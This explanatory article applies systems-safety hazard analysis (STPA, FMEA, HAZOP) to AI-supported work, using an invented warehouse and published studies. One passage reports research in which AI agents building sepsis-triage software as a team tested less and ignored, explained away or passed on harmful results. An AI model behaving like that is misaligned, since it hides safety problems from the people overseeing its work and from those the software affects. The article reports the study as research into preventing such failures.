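# Systems safety for AI-supported work: hazard analysis, human oversight, ethics and prevention by design

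## What systems safety is and how it meets workplace prevention

Systems safety is a branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in systems that combine people, machines, software and management. It attributes accidents to a lack of control over how the whole system behaves, which can have causes other than broken parts and human mistakes. Engineers first used the ideas behind it in the missile and early warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Occupational safety and health, the practice of preventing injury and illness at work, is older. It began with visible dangers in factories, such as open blades and unprotected belts.

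Artificial intelligence (AI) means machine-based systems that infer from input data what to predict, recommend or decide. It brings systems safety and workplace prevention together because an employer who installs it is introducing a complicated engineered system that could also injure workers.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Traditional safety engineering models an accident as a chain of events. Moisture gets into a steel tank and corrodes it, the weakened wall bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone nearby. Breaking the chain at any point, such as by coating the steel or lowering the pressure as the tank ages, prevents the injury. Analysts using this model estimate risk by combining how often each part fails. If two protective devices each fail once in 1,000 demands and fail independently, both will fail together once in a million demands.

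A failure and the failure of its safeguard may not be independent. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a system to keep smoke out of the cabin if a battery malfunctioned. The same malfunction shut down the unit that powered the system, so its valves could not move. The battery's manufacturer had expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

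Accidents in which every part works are harder still to fit into a chain of failures. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the example of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The engines slowing the spacecraft's descent had to stop as soon as sensors on its legs signalled a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded on the way down. This was normal, but the software's requirements did not cover it. The software responded to the signal as specified and shut the engines down while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface.

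In engineering, a component fails when it does not perform the function its requirements define. By this standard, neither the legs nor the software failed, and more reliable legs and software would still have crashed the spacecraft. Leveson places the fault in the design of the system, and one could also say that the people who wrote the requirements failed. Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over time and under given conditions, whereas safety is the absence of accidents. An operator who ignores a written procedure is therefore unreliable, but may prevent an accident if the procedure is wrong for the situation.

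Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, not of any single component. That system can include people far from the accident, as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge shows. The ship had sailed with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule, and the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them. A sister ship had once made the crossing safely with its doors open, but this time the ship was moving fast in shallow water, and its car deck had no dividing walls to contain the flood. The people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the loading had each acted on the information they had, unaware of the combined effect of their decisions.

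### The control loop

If accidents arise from interactions, preventing them means keeping those interactions within limits. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the model for doing this, which comes from control engineering. A controller is a person, an organisation or a program that acts on a process to keep it within limits. It issues control actions, such as an order to open a valve, and receives feedback about how the process responds. It uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its representation of the state of the process. A person's process model is a set of beliefs, while a program's may be the values of a few variables. The controller bases every action on this model, so even a competent controller can do a great deal of damage if its model is wrong.

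In air traffic control, for example, the process is the movement of aircraft through a region of sky, and the limit is a minimum distance between any two of them. Controllers instruct pilots and use radar and radio to track what the aircraft then do. They must also get as many aircraft through as possible, and flying them closer together helps with this but makes the minimum distance harder to maintain.

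The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands shows how a control loop can go wrong. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. The liquid level in a connected vessel then rose too high, and an automatic device closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded. According to Leveson, no physical safety control had failed before the reactor gave way.

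The operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot, an error that is understandable given what they believed. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and no instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising. Like everyone else at the plant, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once proved this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Managers counted on the operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, but did not give them the training or information to do it. Leveson worked from the official accident report and admits that some of the reasons given for management's decisions are guesses. The physical sequence and the operators' lack of information do not depend on those guesses.

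Managers and regulators belong in the model because they are controllers too. A plant manager controls operators through training, instructions and staffing, and a regulator controls the company through rules and inspections. The feedback they receive may be poor or late. Leveson and colleagues built a hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), on this model. Analysts use it to search these control loops for instructions that would create a hazard.

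### Hazard, risk and loss

Workplace prevention and systems safety use the word "hazard" differently. For workplace prevention, *Hazard and Risk* from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to health. Benzene, for example, is a hazard that can cause leukaemia. Bullying is also a hazard, and CCOHS lists anxiety, fear and depression as its possible effects. Risk is the likelihood that a person exposed to a hazard comes to harm. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), in its own *Hazard and Risk*, illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with a spill of water on a floor. If a barrier is put across the entrance to the room, the hazard remains but the risk becomes minimal.

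Leveson and Thomas begin with the loss, which is any outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as an injury, a polluted river or a leaked file. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A nuclear plant that is releasing radioactive material is in a hazardous state whatever the wind direction, and its designers can act on the release but not on the wind. A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want to occur. Being in flight is therefore not a hazard for an aircraft, even though flying may be dangerous, because aircraft are built to fly.

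In the spill example, this means that the hazardous state is people walking on a wet floor. The barrier does more than lower a risk, because it keeps the system out of that state for as long as it is in place. For AI at work, it is convenient to define a hazard broadly enough for both traditions, as a state of the system, or a source of harm in it, that can lead to a loss under bad conditions.

The disagreement about risk is deeper. Leveson measures risk by how well the controls enforce the limits, rather than by the usual combination of probability and severity, because software and people do not fail at random rates that anyone could look up. The drawback is that an analyst can rank losses by severity but cannot give their probability, which a safety officer with a fixed budget would often like to have.

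### The hierarchy of controls and prevention by design

In workplace prevention, the hierarchy of controls ranks, in order of preference, the ways an employer can deal with a hazard it has found. The table uses the version in *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH).

| Level, most preferred first | What it does | An ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
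| Elimination | Removes the hazard at its source | Changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical |
| Substitution | Replaces the source with a safer one | Plant-based printing ink in place of solvent-based ink |
| Engineering controls | Keep the hazard from reaching the worker | A guard over a machine's moving parts |
| Administrative controls | Change how, or for how long, people work near the hazard | Rotating workers through a noisy job |
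| Personal protective equipment | Shields the individual worker | Ear protectors |

The top three levels rank higher because they work without much effort from the people they protect. A guard protects workers even when they are tired or distracted, whereas ear protectors help only if workers wear them properly every time. The ranking is general and does not settle every case. For example, HSA describes laboratories that replaced the solvent benzene with toluene, which is less toxic and is not considered a carcinogen but can severely damage the nervous system.

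Elimination and substitution are hard to fit into a process that already runs, but they may be the simplest and cheapest options while the process is still being designed. Prevention by design means removing or reducing hazards at that stage, whether people are designing equipment, software or a job. NIOSH, which has led a US initiative on it since 2007, calls it prevention through design. NIOSH's *Prevention Through Design* gives the example of ordering stairs with holes already cast for the railings, so that the railings can go up early and protect construction workers as well as later occupants. The definition in NIOSH's *Prevention through Design* extends beyond buildings and machines to new technologies and the organisation of work, which is broad enough to include a program that assigns tasks.

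The two traditions are close on this point. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on systems safety, likewise puts eliminating hazards and substituting harmless materials ahead of adding backup devices. According to NIOSH's *Prevention through Design Process*, the American standard on prevention through design takes its risk management, in simplified form, from system safety. Leveson and Thomas complain that workplace safety has often considered only the worker's behaviour. That criticism is fair to much practice but hardly to the hierarchy, which puts instructions to workers near the bottom.

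An aircraft factory case in their handbook shows what the control loop adds. Large automated vehicles there relied on scanners to avoid hitting people. Workers elsewhere in the company had switched off similar scanners that malfunctioned and held up production. A scanner is an engineering control in the hierarchy, and NIOSH already advises that users should not be able to interfere with such controls. The analysts also considered the next driver, who would assume the scanners were on. They proposed warning lights or an audible tone to alert the driver and everyone nearby that the scanners were off.

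### Three uses of AI at work

AI's place in the control loop depends on what an employer uses it for. When it operates a machine, such as a vehicle or a robot arm, the program is the controller, and the process is the machine and the space around it. The obvious loss is a collision. Baraza and Torrent-Sellens (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Risks in Occupational Safety and Health*, describe robots of this kind that stop when their sensors detect a worker nearby.

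AI may also direct workers. Algorithmic management is software that assigns, paces, monitors or evaluates people's work. The program is again the controller, but the process it controls is people's work, and the losses include strain, exhaustion and unfair dismissal. Baraza and Torrent-Sellens link such systems in large warehouses to more intense work, less autonomy and higher risks to muscles, joints and mental health.

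When AI advises a worker who then decides, the worker is the controller. A nurse reading a program's warning about a patient, or a mechanic reading a program's diagnosis of a fault, receives the output as a kind of feedback. The danger is that the worker has a wrong process model, meaning a mistaken understanding of the patient's condition or the state of the machine.

A safety analysis should classify a product by how it works in practice, whatever its label. For example, a program might suggest routes that delivery drivers are free to decline, but lower a driver's score for each refusal. The supplier may call this advice, but if drivers who value their jobs never decline, the program is directing them.

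Surveys of AI use tend to detect AI that advises workers more reliably than AI that directs them. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. These figures are self-reported, and a warehouse worker who follows a program's instructions all day may not think of that as using AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, which sounds like office work.

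### An invented warehouse

The following warehouse is invented and not based on any real company or accident. In it, 60 pickers take goods off shelves to fill customers' orders, and 12 autonomous vehicles carry the shelves to them. A machine-learning model assigns every task and sets a target time for each. One supervisor is on duty for each eight-hour shift and can override the model. The warehouse runs three shifts a day, every day, and the model is retrained once a week, so each version is in use for 21 shifts.

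The vehicles are AI-controlled machines, and the task model is algorithmic management. The model's output is closer to advice for the supervisor, who can keep or change an assignment. Most of the feedback the model receives is data on which items pickers have scanned and when. Its process model therefore includes stock, positions and speeds, but does not include a sore shoulder or a spill that nobody has entered.

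An accident can happen here without any component failing. Suppose a vehicle correctly stops for a person in the aisle. The shelf arrives late, but the target time for the pick doesn't change, so the picker makes up the lost seconds by cutting across the vehicles' lane. The vehicle, the model and the scanner have all met their specifications, so an inspector who tested each one separately would find no fault.

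### Where each tradition runs short

Systems safety developed around spacecraft, aircraft and chemical plants, where specialists design the system and a loss is usually a single event with a date. NIOSH notes that industries such as aerospace and nuclear power use it mainly to protect facilities, equipment and the surrounding community. Leveson and Thomas hold that the method applies to workplaces unchanged, but they also write that the open literature has few examples. An analyst trained on events such as reactor explosions may not think to list the injury of a picker whose back wears out over three years of slightly too short target times.

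Workplace prevention has long experience of slow harm of this sort, but it relies on an employer or safety officer being able to see the hazard. Anyone can see a wet floor or a missing guard, but very few employers can examine a trained model and tell what working with it will require of a tired worker on a night shift. The CDC, the US health agency to which NIOSH belongs, concedes that checking independently whether an AI system will be safe would be "technically burdensome" for employers, workers and safety practitioners. It adds that a design risk may not show until the system is in use, and may even then be difficult to trace to its source in the algorithm.

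## Hazard analysis: finding unsafe actions in AI-supported work before anyone is hurt

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could hurt people. Analysts can do it before the system runs, or even before anyone has built it. In the four steps of STPA, the method built on the control loop, analysts define losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find unsafe control actions, and build loss scenarios that explain how those actions could happen. Leveson and Thomas teach the steps mainly with aircraft examples. This section applies them to the invented warehouse, which has 60 pickers, 12 autonomous vehicles and one model that assigns every task.

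### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The analysts first ask the people who have a stake in the system what they value, then turn each value into a loss. Pickers value their health and their jobs, so the losses include injury, illness and unfair dismissal. The employer would add late and damaged orders. A loss should not mention a cause, because an entry such as "injury from a faulty scanner" would fix the analysts' attention on scanners before they had considered other causes.

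Hazards come next. Leveson and Thomas recommend a short list, usually no more than seven to ten, and warn against using the word "unsafe" in it, because the hazard is supposed to state what unsafe means. Four will do for the warehouse:

- A person is in the path of a moving vehicle.
- A picker is working at a pace that will cause injury or illness if it goes on.
- A picker is lifting a load that is too heavy or awkward for one person.
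- The record of a picker's work is misleading.

A misleading record can lead to unfair dismissal, and the other hazards can lead to injury or illness. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "nobody may be in the path of a moving vehicle". If somebody is there anyway, another constraint requires the system to detect the person and prevent a collision. Neither constraint specifies a fence or a sensor, because choosing a device this early could rule out a better one.

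The control structure is a diagram of the controllers, with the greatest authority at the top. Control actions run down it and feedback runs up. In the warehouse, the site manager sets staffing and output goals and receives daily totals. The supervisor can override the task model and gets feedback from the model's dashboard and a view of the floor. The task model assigns picks to pickers and journeys to vehicles, and receives scans and vehicle positions. The developer retrains the model every week on the scan records.

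The diagram already shows a gap, because no arrow gives the model information about a picker's fatigue. The supervisor may notice it, but watching 60 pickers one at a time over an eight-hour shift would leave eight minutes for each.

### Four ways an instruction can be unsafe

An unsafe control action is an instruction that creates a hazard in a particular context. Analysts consider four possibilities for each instruction in the control structure. The table shows them for "assign a task with a target time".

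| How the action is unsafe | Example in the warehouse | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The model assigns nothing to a picker while a vehicle blocks the aisle, and the idle minutes lower the picker's hourly rate | Misleading record |
| Given when unsafe | The model assigns a heavy pick with the standard target time to an exhausted picker | Harmful pace |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The model assigns a pick before the vehicle has parked the shelf, and the picker walks out to meet it | Person in a vehicle's path |
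| Stopped too soon | The model cancels a two-person lift for one of the pickers while the other is still holding the load | Load too heavy for one person |
| Kept up too long | The target time goes on running while a stopped vehicle delays the shelf, and the picker cuts across the lane to catch up | Person in a vehicle's path |

Whether an entry belongs in the table depends on context. Assigning heavy picks is part of the model's job and is unsafe here only because of the picker's condition. The withheld task is easy to overlook because a picker with nothing to do appears to be in no danger. STPA groups stopping an instruction too soon and continuing it too long into a single category, which applies only to instructions that stay in force for a while, such as a target time.

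The last row is the accident described earlier, in which no component fails. An analyst filling in this table can find the problem before anyone steps into the lane.

This analysis takes time. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, point out that a system with only 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The growth is linear, at 16 scenarios for each control action, not exponential as they describe it, but that is still a lot for a small team to write and keep up to date.

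### From one cause to a written constraint

In the last step, analysts ask why the controller might take the unsafe action and why people or machines might fail to follow a safe instruction.

In the first hour of her shift, a picker needs 40 seconds for a typical pick. By the seventh hour she is exhausted and her back hurts, but she still scans an item every 40 seconds because that is the target and she wants to protect her score. She keeps up by twisting to reach the shelf instead of fetching the step stool. The model receives the same figures as in the first hour, so its process model describes a picker who can keep working at this speed, and the next heavy pick comes with the standard target time.

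The model has calculated correctly from its data. The supervisor could intervene, but looks at a dashboard of the same scan times. At the end of the week, the developer retrains the model on these scans. The picker's effort to meet the target now counts as evidence that the target was reasonable, and if she sometimes beat it, the next target may be shorter.

Turning the unsafe action round gives a first draft of the constraint: the model must not assign a target time that a picker can meet only by working at a harmful pace. The model cannot obey this, because it has no data on fatigue. A usable version has to refer to things that the model receives and a tester can check:

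> The task model must never set a target time below the minimum for that type of pick and that hour of the shift. The employer sets each minimum from trials with pickers who have already worked that many hours, and retraining the model must not lower it.

The system needs another constraint in case the hazard occurs anyway. If a picker reports that the pace is too high, the model must lengthen the target times at once, and the report must not count against the picker. The reports supply the feedback missing from the control structure. A fatigue sensor on the wrist might supply it too, but would mean monitoring pickers more closely.

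Neither constraint helps when the model gives a safe instruction but people have a reason to ignore it. Suppose the model lengthens a target time, but the site manager pays a bonus for every pick. Many pickers would keep rushing, and the control action to change would be the manager's bonus.

### The same hazard under FMEA and HAZOP

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start with the components, list how each one could fail and what would follow, and then calculate a risk priority number for each failure. According to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), this number depends on how probable the error is, how much it matters and how easily someone would detect it. Teams commonly score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. If a handset that loses scans scored 6, 4 and 3, its number would be 72, and the team would deal with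 it before a fault with a score of 40.

Analysts using FMEA on the harmful pace would find the handset that loses scans, because the picker using it appears slow and has to rush. They would also find a server fault that sent one picker's targets to another. They would probably miss the exhausted picker, because in that case the handset, the server and the model are all working. They could list "target too short" as a model failure, but only if a requirement defined how short is too short.

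A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes closer to finding the hazard. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes it as a structured form of team brainstorming from the 1960s, in which guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" prompt people to think about deviations from the intended design. For the pick rate, "more" prompts the team to ask what happens if pickers work faster than planned, and a good team would soon discuss strained backs and short cuts across the lane. But if the plan is one pick every 40 seconds and the picker keeps to it, there is no deviation to discuss, even though the plan itself is the problem. Leveson and Thomas make it a general rule of STPA that analysts may not assume the specified functions are safe.

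STPA also has gaps here. Its users would record the faulty handset as one cause among many, without recording how often handsets fail, information the maintenance staff need. An analyst who listed only sudden injuries as losses might never consider the exhausted picker.

Leveson and Thomas state that in every evaluation STPA found all the scenarios that the traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. Finding the cause of a real accident is better evidence for the method than a longer list of hazards, though the evidence comes from people who teach STPA.

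Australian researchers Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues report a less favourable result in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. They tried four methods on driverless haulage, an automated underground coal face and a remotely operated coal plant, holding a one-day workshop on each with eight or nine people from the industry. Participants found a simple hazard identification exercise easy to use and the most useful for identifying threats. They rated SAfER, in which analysts consider the strategies workers might adopt, such as guessing or copying a colleague, as the most effective method overall. STPA was useful more narrowly, for finding gaps in the design of the control system. The researchers concluded that no single method was enough.

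These ratings are opinions formed in a hurry. The agenda allotted 75 minutes to each method and put STPA last, at 2:15 p.m., which is hardly a fair test of a method whose users first have to learn its vocabulary. However, many employers would try it under similar conditions.

### Applying the method to AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) is one of the earlier tests of whether STPA needs changing for AI. It analyses a Dutch warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program for adjusting insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA's four steps needed few adaptations, but the list of losses grew beyond death and injury to include performance losses, such as wasted time, and social losses, such as loss of privacy, autonomy and creativity.

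Many of the causes they found lay outside the models. For example, developers often used datasets that another group had collected, and had no way to report problems to that group. Physicians might misunderstand an alarm. Drawing the control structure also meant deciding whether the sepsis program was feedback or a controller. The program's warning is feedback if physicians are free to ignore it, but if the hospital makes them use it, the program constrains their decisions and is therefore a controller.

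Rismani and colleagues met a difficulty that does not arise with older machines. Developers choose a model's training data and architecture but do not control what it learns, so there is little point in limiting the analysis to the model. The researchers did not run another method on the same three systems, so their study shows that people can apply STPA to AI, but not whether FMEA or a good brainstorm would have found the same hazards.

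The diagram also depends on who draws it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola, a program that encodes Dutch welfare law and advises a city's caseworkers on who qualifies for benefits. The eight participants came from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. Six of them corrected and extended a draft map of the system in workshops. The researchers merged the results and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

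The hazard analysis revealed loss scenarios that the register alone would not have. In one, Avola wrongly recommends refusal because an applicant's data is out of date. The caseworker approves the recommendation, either because they trust a program that seems only to apply the law or because they are short of time. An eligible person loses their benefits and complains. The complaint goes back to the caseworker in charge of the case, and since the city tracks no error rates, the developer may never learn that the same mistake keeps happening. An internal assessment described the errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

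The ombudsman's staff were unconvinced. They thought such maps leave out the human story, and one said that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. No caseworkers or benefit claimants took part, so the account of time pressure comes from outsiders. Similarly, a map of the warehouse drawn without the pickers' help would probably leave out the step stool.

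An AI system that only advises can still create hazards. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents one for operators who fuel ships with compressed hydrogen, which can ignite once it makes up 4% of the air. The system estimates the size of a leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings and forecasts where the gas will spread. It can recommend actions, such as switching on ventilation, but cannot carry them out. A conventional shutdown system acts automatically at the 4% limit and should still work if the forecast is wrong.

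The researchers trained and tested the system on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long. Its estimates of the leakage rate were off by 0.052 grams per second on average. Its forecasts, when based on those estimates, were off by about 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen. Flehmig and colleagues consider the errors acceptable and compare the system's best results with the sensors' precision of 1 point. But 2.5 points is a large error next to a limit of 4%, even if the average includes much higher concentrations. The system also severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, the ones operators most need a warning about, because it had few examples to learn from.

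Flehmig and colleagues name STPA as a suitable design technique, but they did not publish a table of unsafe actions or test the AI system with operators. Even a short analysis would raise two concerns. An operator who sees a reassuring forecast may delay ventilation they would otherwise have started. And although the AI software is separate from the shutdown system, it uses copies of that system's sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could give both the operator and the shutdown system wrong information.

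Hazards can also arise between AI systems when each does its assigned work. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by using tools such as a file system. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared a single agent's choice with that of a team in which one agent managed eight others and gave each a module to write.

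With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so results on one task did not predict results on the other. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole. When they came across a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Reviewing each other's modules did not reliably help. The best results came when the manager wrote a safety document for the whole system and appointed one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file.

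The study does not use STPA, but its findings fit STPA's control structure closely. Every module had a controller, but no controller was responsible for the constraint that the software must catch sick patients. The safety document states that constraint, and the safety lead is the missing controller. The researchers took the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the correct one, which is open to question because the teams' software did save money. Still, no one had asked the teams to put cost first. A warehouse that buys its vehicles from one supplier and its task model from another could have the same problem, with each supplier testing its own product and neither responsible for the late shelf.

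### How far to trust the results

STPA gives no probabilities, so a safety officer who can fix only three of thirty problems needs another way to choose. The usual answer is to trace each finding back to a loss and address the worst losses first. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends applying the method in stages for this reason. Hassall and colleagues propose a hybrid in which analysts use STPA to find unsafe actions, then rate the likelihood and impact of each, as in FMEA. They would still have to guess how likely the task model is to exhaust a picker.

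Counting how often the dangerous context occurs is easier. If work is steady, a quarter of all assignments in an eight-hour shift fall in the last two hours, and the employer can check this against its scan records. The safety officer cannot work out the chance of an injury from this figure, but can see that tired pickers receive many assignments in every shift, whereas two-person lifts may be rare.

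Another objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, compared STPA with two other systems-based methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods did only weakly to moderately well on reliability (how far analysts repeated their own results) and validity (how far they agreed with a benchmark). In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton had 30 experts use CAST, a related method for investigating accidents. Analysts agreed with each other significantly more when using CAST than when using two rival methods, although the correlations were again weak to moderate.

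The best response is to use several analysts. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals did poorly with one of the other systems-based methods, but that their pooled analyses were significantly more valid. Experts also thought some of the "false alarms" might be credible risks. The same may well hold for STPA, though this study did not test it. In the warehouse, two groups could fill in the table of unsafe actions separately and then merge their versions.

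The hardest objection to answer is that finding more hazards does not prove that fewer people get hurt. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that two Google engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects that, had Google known about them from the start, would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents. This is some evidence that the method is worthwhile for the effort involved, but the incidents were service failures, and the estimate is a judgement made with hindsight.

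None of these studies compared injury rates in workplaces with and without STPA. The older methods have hardly been tested better. In a search for research on hazard analysis methods, Hassall and colleagues screened over 600 papers and kept 20. Serious accidents are so rare that comparing their rates would take many sites and many years. Strains and sprains are more common, so a large warehouse operator could probably run a useful trial on those. Until someone does, the main arguments for STPA are that it can explain accidents that other methods cannot, and that it can be used before the design is fixed, when changes are cheap.

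### Letting a language model do the analysis

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can list hazards in minutes. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that this could bring hazard analysis to ordinary software, whose developers rarely have the time or training for it. Their one worked example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing the losses for hazards cost less than two dollars.

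Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of some of the results, such as the chatbot sending people to ecologically sensitive areas. Other results would not count as hazards under the handbook's rules. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution. The total of 50 is also far above the recommended seven to ten. Hong and colleagues leave it to people to judge which results are relevant, and they designed controls for only three of the 50.

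Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft braking system taken from the STPA handbook. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe actions and 49 of the scenarios to be correct and useful. The figure for scenarios looks too high, because 22 of them concerned hazards from unrelated systems, which the researchers had included in the prompt. One described a satellite that could not send its scientific data, and the reviewers still marked it correct and useful. The researchers also acknowledge that the handbook may have been in the model's training data.

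Earlier tests were less encouraging. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports one in which about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4 needed correction by an expert. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are probably out of date. The greater problem is that counting the good entries in a list doesn't show which hazards are missing from it.

Siddique is concerned about these errors of omission. When a hazard is missing from the AI's draft, reviewers have no entry to correct, and reading the draft may make them less likely to think of the hazard. Siddique describes four mechanisms. The draft's categories limit which hazards come to mind. Checking the existing entries takes time that reviewers could have spent looking for others. Reviewers lose confidence in hazards that the AI did not list. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes allow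 less time for the whole job.

A short calculation shows how these could combine. Suppose that an engineer working alone finds 85% of all safety issues and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer were unaffected by the draft, they would also find 85% of what the AI had missed, and together they would reach about 95%. Siddique instead multiplies the engineer's chance of finding a missed issue by a factor for each mechanism: 0.8 for the categories, 0.3 for attention, 0.7 for confidence and 0.6 for time. The product is about 0.1, so the chance falls from 85% to less than 9%. The share of issues found is then

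0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68.

By this calculation, an engineer who reviews the AI's draft finds 68%, well below the 85% they would find alone. Reversing the order, so that the engineer finishes an analysis before asking the AI to look for gaps, raises the result to 90%. If people and the AI work separately and someone merges their lists, the result is 88%. Using the AI only for formatting and cross-references gives 84%.

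Siddique calculated these percentages from factors chosen as plausible values, and says that nobody has measured those factors in safety engineering. The comparison is also uneven because the 88% assumes three human analysts and the 68% assumes only one reviewer. Using three reviewers in the formula for the AI's draft raises its result to about 73%, and using one analyst in the formula for the human analysts lowers theirs to 84%, so the AI's draft still has the worst result. Siddique also mistakenly states that the AI would have to find 74% of issues for a review of its draft to match the engineer working alone, but the paper's formula gives 84%.

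That threshold matters more as models improve. If an AI system found 90% of the issues, the formula would put the reviewed draft at 91%, ahead of the engineer, but the reviewer would still miss more than nine in ten of the issues that the AI had missed. The general worry has some experimental support. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. A fairly simple experiment could settle whether safety engineers react in the same way.

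The software around the language model can add its own errors, for instance by letting a faulty analysis through to the final report. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to this type of tool. The controllers in that analysis include the language model, the program that validates its output, the step that releases the finished document and the engineer on call.

In the warehouse, pickers, the supervisor and a safety specialist would do well to fill in the table of unsafe actions before any of them sees an AI's version. They could then give their table to a language model and ask what is missing. A model trained on a lot of text about warehouses might well suggest the spill in the aisle or the blocked fire exit, but someone who has twisted to avoid fetching the step stool is more likely to mention that hazard.

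## What counts as a hazard when software assigns and paces the work

For the invented warehouse, the analysts listed a harmful pace as a hazard, but not the model that sets the pace. A safety officer could reasonably ask why, since the employer bought the model and, if nobody had a bad back before it arrived, it looks like the cause.

A program that can wear people out seems to qualify as a hazard under the definition used in workplace prevention. In systems safety, the hazard is the state the program brings about, such as a picker working too fast for too long. The systems safety definition is more useful to someone who has to fix the problem, because the same program might hurt nobody if its target times were longer.

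### Algorithmic hygiene

Industrial hygiene is the practice of recognising, measuring and controlling exposures at work, such as dust or noise. John Sadowski (2025), in *You vs. the Robot Factory*, calls for a software equivalent, "algorithmic hygiene", which would link a system's characteristics to its effects on workers' health. The precedent is nanotechnology, where safety researchers made progress by treating nanomaterials as chemicals and extending existing methods.

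Sadowski prefers the term "trained algorithm" to "artificial intelligence" because it describes a process in which someone used a set of data to produce the software's behaviour. The algorithm is also distinct from the machine that contains it. A self-driving forklift can hit people whether it runs on a trained algorithm or fixed rules.

The framework's central claim is that software can directly create psychosocial hazards but not "tangible" ones, meaning physical, chemical or biological hazards. Because software has no physical substance, it can only change the risk from machines and substances that are already there. It can create psychosocial hazards by changing how employers organise work, which skills workers need and how people at work treat each other.

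Sadowski applies this to three systems in an imagined chemical factory. A forklift that steers by machine vision presents the same collision hazard as older industrial robots, but the likelihood of a collision is different and so are the controls needed. A ventilation system that detects people in each room adds no chemicals to the air, but it can increase or reduce workers' exposure to those already there. A program that manages workers through a chatbot has no physical part, but one of its instructions could send somebody to the wrong valve. Fear of such an accident is a psychosocial hazard even if the accident never happens.

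The framework also classifies system characteristics that can affect these hazards, including poor training data, too much or too little trust in the algorithm, mistrust between workers and managers, changes in skills and pace, and ordinary faults in security or hardware. The pace can be too slow as well as too fast, since a worker who rarely has to take control may have too little to do.

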